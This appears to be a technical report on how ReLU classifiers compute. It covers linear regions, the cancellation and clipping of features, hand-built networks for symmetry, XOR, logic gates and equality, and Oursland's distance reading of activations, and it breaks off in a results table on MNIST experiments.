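# How ReLU networks classify: piecewise-linear geometry and the cancelling of features

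## What does a ReLU network compute when it classifies an input?

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network whose units compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit", the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Alston Householder used the function in 1941 in an abstract model of biological nerve networks, and Kunihiko Fukushima used it in 1969 in a network for extracting visual features. It became common again in machine learning around 2010 and remains one of the most popular activation functions, which are the functions that units apply to their weighted sums.

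A ReLU classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and gives a score for each class, such as "cat" and "dog". It computes the scores using only addition, multiplication by constants, and replacing negative numbers with zero. A person could do this arithmetic by hand for a small network.

### One neuron and its line

A ReLU network is made of neurons. A neuron has a weight for each of its inputs and a constant called the bias. Its pre-activation is the weighted sum of its inputs plus the bias, and its output is the ReLU of the pre-activation. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the network classifies.

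Take a neuron with two inputs, x1 and x2, with weights 2 and −1 and bias −1:

h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2 − 1)

The pre-activation is zero along the line 2x1 − x2 = 1, positive on one side of it and negative on the other.

| Input (x1, x2) | Pre-activation | Output h1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2 − 3 − 1 = −2 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
| (4, 1) | 8 − 1 − 1 = 6 | 6 |

On the positive side of the line, the output grows in proportion to the distance from the line. That distance is the pre-activation divided by √5, the length of the weight vector (2, −1), so (4, 1) is three times as far from the line as (2, 1) and gets three times the output. On the negative side, the output is zero at any distance. The input (0, 9) has a pre-activation of −10 and is much further from the line than (1, 3), but both get an output of zero. The same holds with more inputs, except that the line becomes a plane for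 three inputs and a hyperplane for more than three.

### From scores to a prediction

A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers, and the outputs of each are the inputs of the next layer. The last layer usually has no ReLU. For each class, it computes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs and adds a bias to get a score, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

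We can turn the single neuron into a small classifier by adding a second neuron, h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and two classes, A and B. Let the logit of A be h1 − h2 and the logit of B be 1 for every input. The network then predicts A only where h1 exceeds h2 by more than 1.

| Input | h1 | h2 | Logit of A | Logit of B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0 | 3 | −3 | 1 | B |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | B |
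| (4, 1) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | A |

Most classifiers convert logits into numbers that look like probabilities, usually with softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. It gives the predicted class a confidence of 98% for (1, 3) and 73% for each of the other two inputs. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so it never changes the prediction.

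The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal. Here that means h1 − h2 = 1. The point (3, 1), halfway between the last two inputs in the table, lies on this boundary.

### One affine map per region

A neuron is on for an input if its pre-activation is above zero, and off otherwise. An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and off. The pattern is (off, on) for the input (1, 3) and (on, on) for (2, 1) and (4, 1). A linear region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern. In the example, the lines 2x1 − x2 = 1 and x1 + x2 = 1 cut the plane into four wedges, one for each possible pattern. Crossing one of the lines switches one neuron, and *Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU Transition Graphs* (2025) defines two regions as neighbours if their patterns differ in exactly one unit.

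Within a region the whole network reduces to a single affine map, that is, a linear function plus a constant. To see why, collect the hidden layer's weights in a matrix W1 and its biases in a vector b1, and the output layer's in W2 and b2. The network is f(x) = W2 ReLU(W1 x + b1) + b2. Now let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. For the input in question, multiplying by D has the same effect as applying the ReLU, so

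f(x) = W2 D (W1 x + b1) + b2

= (W2 D W1) x + (W2 D b1 + b2).

D is the same for every input in the region, so both brackets are constant. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) notes that the network is nonlinear only because these on-off masks vary with the input.

In the example, the logit of A is (2x1 − x2 − 1) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = x1 − 2x2 where both neurons are on, 2x1 − x2 − 1 where only h1 is on, 1 − x1 − x2 where only h2 is on, and 0 where both are off. The logit is linear in each region, so the decision boundary is straight inside each region it crosses. The boundary follows x1 − 2x2 = 1 where both neurons are on, bends at (1, 0), and continues along 2x1 − x2 = 2 where h2 is off.

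Deeper networks obey the same rule, applied layer by layer. With two hidden layers the formula becomes

f(x) = W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3,

where D1 and D2 record the on and off neurons of the two layers. If the first layer's output is an affine function of x on some region, so is every weighted sum of it, and D2 only sets some of those sums to zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write this out for any depth. They also describe the region around an input as an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden neuron, so every region is convex with flat sides. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) has the same product of matrices and draws the practical consequence: two inputs in the same region share the same matrix and the same constant at every layer. How many regions there are is a separate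 matter; the number can grow rapidly with depth.

The biases determine where the regions are. Without them, every boundary in the example would pass through the origin. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) notes that, in general, the regions of a bias-free network are cones and the network's map on each region is linear with no added constant.

Definitions of a region differ slightly between authors. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) defines an affine region as a maximal connected set, with a non-empty interior, on which the network is affine, without reference to the neurons. This usually gives the same regions as the definition based on activation patterns, but not always. For example, a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero divides the inputs into two activation patterns without changing the map. The rest of this report uses the activation-pattern definition,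 under which those are two regions.

As an input moves away from the origin along any ray, it eventually stays in one region, where the affine formula makes the logits change at constant rates. If the rates differ between classes, the gap between the logits grows without limit. Hein and colleagues use this to prove that if no region's matrix has two identical rows, softmax confidence in some class tends to 100% along almost any ray. In the example, tripling (4, 1) to (12, 3) raises the confidence in A from 73% to 99%. The condition fails where both neurons are off. Both logits are constant there, so the confidence in B stays at 73% however far the input moves.

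### Features, and three places where a signal can disappear

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The term is looser than the others used here, and can mean an input coordinate, such as x1 or the brightness of one pixel. It can also mean a neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers inspected language networks one neuron at a time and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Finally, a feature can be a direction in the space of a layer's outputs, which is a particular mixture of neurons. In the example, the logit of A depends on the direction (1, −1), which gives h1 − h2, and neither neuron represents that difference alone.

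*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) gives a formula for features as directions. A layer's output vector is a sum of fixed feature vectors, each multiplied by a number that measures how strongly its feature is present in the input. The formula allows more feature vectors than neurons, so it allows for superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists other senses of "feature", including the components of a circuit, and attributes the ambiguity to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis". The ambiguity does little harm in describing the arithmetic of a single layer, as long as one says which sense is meant.

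Whichever sense applies, a signal on its way from the input to the logits can disappear in three places:

- **Before the ReLU.** At the input (1, 1), x1 contributes 2 to the pre-activation of h1, x2 contributes −1 and the bias −1. The sum is zero and there is nothing to pass on. This is cancellation before the ReLU.
- **At the ReLU.** At (1, 3) the sum is −2, and the ReLU replaces it with zero. This is clipping.
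- **After the ReLU.** At (2, 1) both neurons are on, each with an output of 2, and the output weights subtract one from the other. The logit of A is 0. This is cancellation after the ReLU.

The residual activation is what is left after cancelling and clipping. At (4, 1) it is 6 − 4 = 2, enough to exceed the logit of B.

Clipping by the ReLU and cancellation after it can both make a logit zero, but only clipping removes information from the hidden outputs. Once h1 has been clipped, no later weight can recover from it whether its pre-activation was −2 or −10. At (2, 1), the two outputs cancel in the logit but are still available, so another logit with weights 1 and 1 would equal 4. Someone looking only for inactive neurons would miss this cancellation. Combined in the right way, clipping and cancellation let one small layer solve problems that no single line can, and XOR is the standard example.

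"Feature cancellation" is not a settled name for any of this. The literature also speaks of inhibition, interference, truncation and zero activation.

### Which networks the formula covers

The affine formula is exact for many kinds of networks. Hein and colleagues list fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, skip connections, and average and max pooling, with ReLU or leaky ReLU as the activation and a linear output layer. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position of an image, which is equivalent to multiplying by a weight matrix with many repeated entries and zeros. A residual layer adds its input back to its output, and the sum of two affine maps is affine. Max pooling keeps the largest of several values, and since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), it only adds more on-off switches to the pattern. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant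 instead of clipping them to zero, so the formula still holds with that constant in place of the zeros in D.

Most current language models fall outside this family. The original transformer, on which they are based, used ReLU in its feed-forward blocks. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) reports that BERT and the early GPT models replaced it with GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape, and that many later models use SwiGLU. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) surveys 18 models, including Llama-3, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds a smooth or gated function in every one. One exception is the Nemotron-3 architecture, used in the experiments in *Training nGPT* (2026), which squares the output of the ReLU. The squared ReLU still sets negative sums to exactly zero, but it is curved for positive sums, so the map on a region is no longer affine.

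For GELU, the regions are a fair approximation away from their boundaries and a poor one close to them. GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the neuron h1 used GELU, a pre-activation of 6 would give 6.00 and one of −2 would give −0.05, close to the ReLU's zero. The difference is larger near the boundary, where 0.5 gives 0.35 instead of 0.5, and −0.5 gives −0.15 instead of 0. In *λ-GELU*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) study z·Φ(λz), in which a larger λ makes the switch sharper. At λ = 5 the output for −0.5 is −0.003, but the function becomes the ReLU only in the limit of infinite λ. They point out that smooth activations rarely produce exact zeros, and that methods which explain a network exactly, region by region, rely on piecewise-linear structure.

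SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted gated unit in modern language models, departs further. It computes two linear functions of the input, passes one through a smooth curve that resembles the ReLU, and multiplies the results. Where the curve is close to zero, the unit is nearly off, much as in a ReLU network. Where the curve is close to a straight line, the unit multiplies two linear functions, so its output is quadratic rather than affine, however far the input lies from the boundary. The formula also fails for a transformer's attention layers, whatever activation function the feed-forward blocks use, because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.

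## How can a layer cancel some inputs and respond to others?

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a small network that classifies by cancelling inputs in its weighted sums. The network was one of the paper's demonstrations of back-propagation, a training procedure that works out how each weight affects the error and adjusts all the weights to reduce it.

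### The mirror-symmetry network

The task is to decide whether a row of six binary digits reads the same from both ends. The input 110011 does, and 110001 does not. Of the 64 possible inputs, 8 are symmetric, because the first three digits fix the last three. Rumelhart and colleagues point out that a single digit gives no evidence about symmetry, so an output unit that only adds up evidence from separate digits cannot solve the task. It needs a hidden layer. Theirs has two units. Training started from small random weights and took 1,425 passes through the 64 inputs, and it produced these hidden weights:

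| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left unit | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Right unit | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

Every weight has a partner of equal size and opposite sign at the mirror-image position. Leaving the bias aside, the left unit's sum is therefore

14.2(x1 − x6) − 3.6(x2 − x5) + 7.2(x3 − x4),

and each bracket is zero when its two digits match. For 110011 the sum is 14.2 − 3.6 + 3.6 − 14.2 = 0. For 110001 the contribution of x5 is missing, which leaves 14.2 − 3.6 − 14.2 = −3.6. The right unit's sums are 0 and +3.6.

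The opposite signs ensure that every symmetric input gives zero. They do not ensure that every other input gives something else, because two mismatched pairs could offset each other. The sizes of the weights prevent this. They are close to the ratio 1:2:4, and with weights of exactly 4, −1 and 2 on the first three digits, the eight possible left halves give eight different sums:

| Left half | 010 | 000 | 011 | 001 | 110 | 100 | 111 | 101 |
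|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The right half of the input subtracts the sum that its mirror image would give in the left half. The total is zero only if this equals the left half's sum, which happens with the published weights only when the halves mirror each other. Weights of 3, −1 and 2 would also cancel some asymmetric inputs. The left halves 110 and 001 would both give 2, so the asymmetric input 110100 would give 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. The published weights give 14.2 − 3.6 − 7.2 = 3.4 for the same input, which is the closest any asymmetric input comes to zero in the left unit.

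Other ratios, such as 2:3:4, also work, because no combination of 2, 3 and 4 with plus and minus signs adds up to zero. But training tends to arrive at 1:2:4. A modern re-run, *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, trained the same architecture from 30 random starts, with the digits coded as −1 and +1. Twenty runs classified all 64 inputs correctly, and 17 of those had the 1:2:4 ratio, though not always with the largest weights on the same pair. In one run, the left half of a hidden unit had the weights −1.90, 3.79 and −7.55, and the right half had the same sizes with the signs reversed. The other ten runs stalled. Four of them answered "not symmetric" for every input, which is correct for 56 of the 64 inputs.

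The network needs two hidden units because a mismatch can push a sum in either direction. A unit with the left unit's weights that comes on only for positive sums would miss 110001, but the right unit covers that case. The output unit has a bias of 6.4 and a weight of −8.8 from each hidden unit. If both hidden units are off, the output unit's sum is 6.4 and it comes on, meaning "symmetric". If one hidden unit is fully on, the sum drops to −2.4 and the output unit goes off.

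These were sigmoid units, not ReLU units. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0, so a hidden unit whose inputs cancelled perfectly would still output 0.5. Negative hidden biases prevent this by lowering the sum for symmetric inputs to the low part of the curve. In the re-run, the hidden activity on symmetric inputs was about 0.08, and it could not be exactly zero because a sigmoid's output is always positive.

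### The same job with ReLU units

A ReLU does reach zero, and it does so at exactly the point where the weights cancel. Give one ReLU neuron the left unit's weights and another the same weights with every sign reversed, both without a bias. Their pre-activations are z and −z, and their outputs add up to the absolute value of z:

|z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z)

If z is positive, the first term is z and the ReLU clips the second to zero. If z is negative, the ReLU clips the first term to zero and the second is −z, which is positive. If z is zero, both terms are zero. Together, the two neurons therefore measure the size of a mismatch regardless of its direction.

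Let the score for "symmetric" be 1 − ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). It is 1 for all eight symmetric inputs, −2.6 for 110001, and at most −2.4 for every asymmetric input, so a threshold at zero separates the two groups.

Adding z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) to the identity |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) and halving the result shows that a single ReLU neuron outputs ½|z| + ½z. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form, in which any activation function made of two straight pieces that meet at the origin with different slopes is a multiple of |z| plus a multiple of z. When two ReLU neurons have opposite weights, adding their outputs cancels the z terms and leaves |z|, while subtracting one output from the other cancels the |z| terms and leaves z. A pair of ReLU neurons can therefore also carry a signal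 through a layer unchanged, including its negative values.

A single unit can replace the pair if it uses a different activation function. *PReLU* (2024) studies the parametric ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by an adjustable slope. With a slope of −1, it becomes the absolute value. Computing the absolute value with ordinary ReLUs takes two units, because the output of a single ReLU never falls as z rises.

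### Two networks for XOR

XOR, or "exclusive or", is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. With only two digits, mirror symmetry means x1 = x2, so XOR is the symmetry task with the answers swapped.

No single weighted sum w1x1 + w2x2 + b can be positive for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and zero or negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding the sums for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w1 + w2 + 2b, which would have to be positive. Adding the sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives the same total, which would have to be zero or negative.

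Applying the absolute-value identity to z = x1 − x2 solves the problem. The result is the difference network:

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) = |x1 − x2|

*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) uses this function as its baseline solution to XOR, with hidden weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and output weights (1, 1). *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) derives the same network and notes that it is one of infinitely many solutions, all of which need at least two ReLUs.

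The stripe network is another solution with two ReLUs:

ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The notes *6 deep feedforward networks* follow the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, which uses this network as its worked example. Both of its hidden neurons add the inputs, and only their biases differ. Here is every hidden value for both networks:

| Input | ReLU(x1 − x2) | ReLU(x2 − x1) | Difference network | ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | Stripe network |
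|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The outputs agree in all four rows, but the networks reach the zero for (1, 1) differently. In the difference network, the inputs cancel before the ReLU, so both pre-activations are 1 − 1 = 0 and both neurons output 0. In the stripe network, both neurons are on, with outputs of 2 and 1, which cancel after the ReLU when the output weights combine them.

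The difference network's hidden values are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so later layers must give those two inputs the same output. Its hidden values do differ between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The stripe network instead merges (0, 1) with (1, 0) and keeps (0, 0) separate from (1, 1).

The two networks also give different outputs on inputs other than the four binary ones. The difference network gives zero whenever the inputs are equal, as at (0.5, 0.5) and (7, 7). The stripe network gives 1 for (0.5, 0.5) and 14 − 26 = −12 for (7, 7), and is positive only in the band where x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2. Checking the truth table therefore cannot show which of the two functions a network has implemented. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron networks from random starts and obtained six distinct solutions, in two families.

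Contributions can also cancel completely after the ReLU, as in what Theiss and colleagues call "zero groups", sets of neurons whose contributions to the output cancel for every input. The simplest case is two identical neurons with output weights of 1 and −1. Both can be strongly active without changing the output, so activity in a hidden neuron doesn't show that the network uses it. Conversely, both inputs to the difference network matter at (1, 1) even though no hidden neuron is active, which makes it harder to credit the output to particular inputs.

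### Logic gates

The stripe network is a combination of two simpler operations, AND and OR. For binary inputs, AND is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR is 1 if at least one is. With s = x1 + x2, their ReLU forms are

AND = ReLU(s − 1)

OR = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1).

| s | AND | OR | OR − AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |

XOR is OR without the case where both inputs are on. Subtracting AND from OR gives ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1), which is the stripe network. The second neuron's output weight is −2 because one unit keeps OR from rising to 2 when both inputs are on, and the other subtracts AND.

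In AND, the bias of −1 cancels one active input and lets the second through. For k inputs the bias becomes −(k − 1), so the neuron outputs 0 unless all k inputs are active. *Logical Activation Functions* (Lowe, Earle and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar comparison for a unit that outputs only the sign of its sum. With both weights equal to 1, a bias of −1.5 gives AND and −0.5 gives OR.

Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, builds larger circuits from such gates and sets every weight by hand, without training. His OR uses two layers. The neuron ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) is on only if both inputs are 0, and ReLU(1 − z) in the next layer reverses the answer. A half adder, which adds two binary digits, then takes three layers. For the input (1, 1) they compute:

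1. AND = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and "neither" = ReLU(1 − 1 − 1) = 0.
2. "Not both" = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 and OR = ReLU(1 − 0) = 1.
3. The sum digit, ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, and the carry digit, ReLU(1 − 0) = 1.

The result is 10, which is two in binary. The sum digit is XOR again, now as "not both" AND OR.

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) extends the stripe network to any number of inputs. For three inputs, the formula is ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2), where s is now the sum of all three. It gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 as s goes from 0 to 3, because each additional neuron reverses the slope of the total when it turns on. The paper also applies a ReLU to the whole expression, which doesn't change the output for binary inputs.

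They claim these identities only for inputs of exactly 0 or 1. For other inputs, the AND neuron can be wrong. It gives a reasonable 0.8 for (0.9, 0.9), but it gives 2 for (3, 0) because the large first input makes up for the missing second one. Subtracting a second ReLU would cap the output at 1. *The Median is Easier than it Looks* (2026) does this with the expression ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 1), which limits any number to the range from 0 to 1. The capped output for (3, 0) would be 1, which is closer to the correct answer of 0 but still wrong.

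### An exact test for equality

The symmetry network and the difference network are silent when things match. Often a later layer needs the opposite, a neuron or group of neurons that is active only for a match. For whole numbers, three ReLUs are enough:

E(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − 2 ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − 1)

| z | ReLU(z + 1) | −2 ReLU(z) | ReLU(z − 1) | E(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
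| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | −10 | 4 | 0 |

For whole numbers c and t, let z = c − t. The expression ReLU(z + 1) − 2ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − 1) is 1 if c and t are equal and 0 otherwise. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) write the test in this form in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*. If z is negative, all three ReLUs output 0. If z is positive, each ReLU outputs its input unchanged, and the weighted outputs cancel: (z + 1) − 2z + (z − 1) = 0.

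*The Median is Easier than it Looks* uses a version that passes on a number x between 0 and 1 when a whole number s is zero, and blocks it otherwise:

ReLU(x + s) − ReLU(x + s − 1) − ReLU(s) + ReLU(s − 1)

With x = 0.7 and s = 0, this gives 0.7. With the same x and s = 2, it gives 2.7 − 1.7 − 2 + 1 = 0. With x = 1, it reduces to the equality test.

Over the real numbers, E(z) is tent-shaped. It rises from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = 0 and falls back to 0 at z = 1, so a mismatch of 0.5 gives 0.5. No choice of weights removes the slopes entirely, because a network of affine maps and ReLUs is continuous, while a test for exact equality of real numbers jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point (*Ask, and it shall be given*, 2024).

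One way around this is to add a discontinuous operation. If σ is the sign of x − y (−1, 0 or 1), then 1 − ReLU(σ) − ReLU(−σ) is 1 when x = y and 0 otherwise. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) uses this form to compare two numbers inside a transformer, and *Ask, and it shall be given* obtains the sign from layer normalisation, which divides a value by its own size.

Another way is to make the slopes steep enough for the numbers in use. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) uses a slope of 2^(q+1) to build thresholds for numbers of a fixed precision q. When q = 3, the numbers are 1/8 apart and the slope is 16. A number one step below the threshold produces 16 × 1/8 = 2, and ReLU(1 − 2) = 0. The threshold is exact for every number the format can hold, but a steep slope magnifies any error in the input.

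### The bias as a tolerance

Mismatches of no importance should not get through. Rumelhart and colleagues note that a bias is equivalent to a threshold of the opposite sign. Giving both neurons of an absolute-value pair a bias of −t has this effect:

ReLU(z − t) + ReLU(−z − t) = ReLU(|z| − t)

Nothing passes until the mismatch exceeds t, and beyond that only the excess passes. Here is the residual activation for the symmetry weights with several values of t, taking the right neuron's weights as exact negatives of the left's:

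| Tolerance t | 110011 (z = 0) | 110100 (z = 3.4) | 110001 (z = −3.6) | Asymmetric inputs with no response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0 of 56 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0 of 56 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 of 56 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 of 56 |

Any tolerance below 3.4 does not change the classification. At 3.5, the network can no longer distinguish 110100 or its reversal, 001011, from a symmetric input. At 4, the same is also true of every input with |z| = 3.6, including those where x2 and x5 are the only mismatched pair. The best tolerance is therefore larger than any mismatch the network should ignore and smaller than any it should detect.

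The output layer can also provide a tolerance. The score 1 − |z| is positive when the mismatch |z| is below 1, so it accepts the same inputs as a hidden bias of −1. But only the hidden bias keeps small mismatches from reaching later layers.

### Noise and unequal weights

Real inputs are rarely exact, so their weighted sum rarely cancels to exactly zero. Suppose a sensor reads 110011 as (1.02, 0.97, 0.01, 0.03, 1.00, 0.99). The left unit's sum is now 14.2 × 0.03 + 3.6 × 0.03 − 7.2 × 0.02 = 0.39 instead of zero. Without a bias, this unit turns on even though the original pattern is symmetric, but with t = 1, both units stay off.

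The weights determine how much noise a tolerance can absorb. The absolute values of the left unit's six weights add up to 50, so if every digit is off by at most ε, the weighted sum is off by at most 50ε. Symmetric inputs then stay below 50ε, and asymmetric inputs stay above 3.4 − 50ε. A tolerance of 1.7, halfway between 0 and 3.4, separates them as long as ε is below 0.034. Doubling all the weights would not help, because it would double the effect of the noise as well as the 3.4 gap.

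Noise behaves differently depending on where the cancellation takes place. In the XOR networks, let x1 be 1.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half, with x2 = 1:

| Input | Difference network | Stripe network |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1) | 0.1 | 2.1 − 2.2 = −0.1 |
| (0.9, 1) | 0.1 | 1.9 − 1.8 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0 | 2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2 |

The difference network turns both positive and negative errors into positive outputs, so averaging over many inputs does not remove them. The stripe network's errors keep their signs and average out at this input. But unlike the stripe network, the difference network does not respond to an error that both inputs share, such as a change in the brightness of a whole image.

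Unequal weights cause an error that grows with the input. If one hidden neuron of the difference network computes ReLU(x1 − 0.98x2), the input (1, 1) gives 0.02, which a small bias would remove. The input (100, 100) gives 2, which is more than the response to a mismatch between 0 and 1. A tolerance of 0.1 covers the error only for inputs up to 5. The tolerance therefore has to account for both the range of the inputs and the precision of the weights.

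The equality test is vulnerable for the same reason, because when z is above zero it subtracts large activations from each other. If the two numbers differ by 100, then z = 100 and the test computes 101 − 200 + 99 = 0. With a middle weight of −1.98 instead of −2, an error of 1%, the result is 101 − 198 + 99 = 2, which is twice the response to a true match.

Clipping can protect against this. The expression ReLU(1 − ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z)) describes the same tent as the equality test, but it needs a second layer of ReLUs. At z = 100 its outer pre-activation is −99, or −100 with a 1% error in the weight on ReLU(z). The outer ReLU turns either number into zero, so far from a match the output no longer depends on two large numbers being exactly equal. A weight error still slightly changes the height of the tent near z = 0.

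## Is a class marked by a neuron's response or by its silence?

When the ReLU version of the symmetry network receives a symmetric input, both of its hidden neurons output zero. A researcher who collected the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly would find only asymmetric ones and would probably label the neurons "mismatch detectors". That label is correct, but the two neurons also measure how far an input is from being symmetric, so zero output from both identifies the symmetric class.

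Most researchers take a large activation to mean that a feature is present. Alan Oursland, an independent researcher, traces this intensity reading to the artificial neuron that McCulloch and Pitts proposed in 1943 and to Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958. He argues instead for a distance reading, in which a hidden unit measures how far the input lies from a learned prototype, so a small or zero activation means a close match. If a unit is highly active for images of the digit 0, it is a detector of zeros under the intensity reading, whereas under the distance reading it measures how unlike the other nine digits the image is.

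### From a linear unit to a distance

Oursland's argument starts from the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean of a cluster in units of the cluster's spread. If the standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 10 in another, a step of 10 counts as 5 in the first direction and as 1 in the second. For a cluster with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records the spreads and correlations, the distance is

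D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Oursland (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, splits this into separate directions. The principal components of a cluster are perpendicular directions v1, v2 and so on, along which the data are uncorrelated. If λ1, λ2 and so on are the variances in these directions, then

D(x)² = (v1·(x − μ))²/λ1 + (v2·(x − μ))²/λ2 + …

The distance along a single direction v with variance λ is |v·(x − μ)|/√λ. Setting w = v/√λ and b = −v·μ/√λ turns this into |w·x + b|, a linear unit followed by an absolute value.

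Take a cluster with mean (5, 2) and a standard deviation of 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The weights are (0.3, 0.4) and the bias is −2.3. The last column shows a ReLU unit whose boundary lies two standard deviations above the mean:

| Input | w·x + b | Absolute value | ReLU(w·x + b − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (8, 6) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, −2) | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| (9, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

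The last input is as far from the mean as the two above it, but it lies at right angles to the unit's direction, so the unit outputs zero. A single unit can only place the input on a line (or a hyperplane, in higher dimensions). Measuring the full distance takes one unit per direction, and Oursland leaves the next layer to combine their outputs. He does not expect trained units to find the exact principal components. Once the data are rescaled so that the cluster is round, any rotation of the axes gives the same distances, so many sets of weights work equally well.

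A single ReLU unit represents the prototype less specifically than the absolute value does, because it outputs zero on an entire half-space. The unit in the table gives zero for the cluster mean and also for (2, −2), which is 2.5 standard deviations away as measured by the absolute value. A pair of ReLU units can still compute the absolute value. Oursland's theoretical paper instead proposes ReLU(−(w·x + b) + δ), which puts the boundary just outside the cluster. Its output ranges from 0 to 2δ across the cluster, which preserves an input's position within the cluster, but the mean gets δ and no longer has the smallest output.

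The derivation also works backwards for any linear unit with nonzero weights. If v = w/‖w‖, λ = 1/‖w‖² and μ is any point on the unit's boundary, then |w·x + b| is a Mahalanobis distance from μ. For example, if an absolute value replaces the ReLU of neuron h1 from this report's first example, which has weights (2, −1) and bias −1, the neuron gives the distance from (1, 1) for a variance of 1/5. This is true even if there is no cluster at (1, 1), so the algebra shows only that a unit can measure the distance to a cluster. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained units do.

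### Shifting, scaling and capping activations

In *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, Oursland (2024) looked for evidence in small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Each network had one hidden layer, with either ReLU or absolute-value units, and a linear output layer for the ten digits. He trained 20 networks of each type for 5,000 passes through the training images. Test accuracy was 95.6% for the ReLU networks and 95.3% for the absolute-value networks.

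He then changed the hidden pre-activations of the trained networks in three ways. The first was to shift them by a percentage of each unit's range, which moves the unit's boundary and should lower accuracy if the network relies on small distances from that boundary. When shifting, he also shrank the outputs to keep the largest values roughly in place. The other two changes targeted intensity. Scaling multiplied the values by a constant, and capping replaced any value above a ceiling with the ceiling itself. The accuracies are averages on the training images, which he used to probe what the networks had learned from them.

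| Change | ReLU | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.33% | 99.99% |
| Scaled to 1000% | 98.33% | 99.99% |
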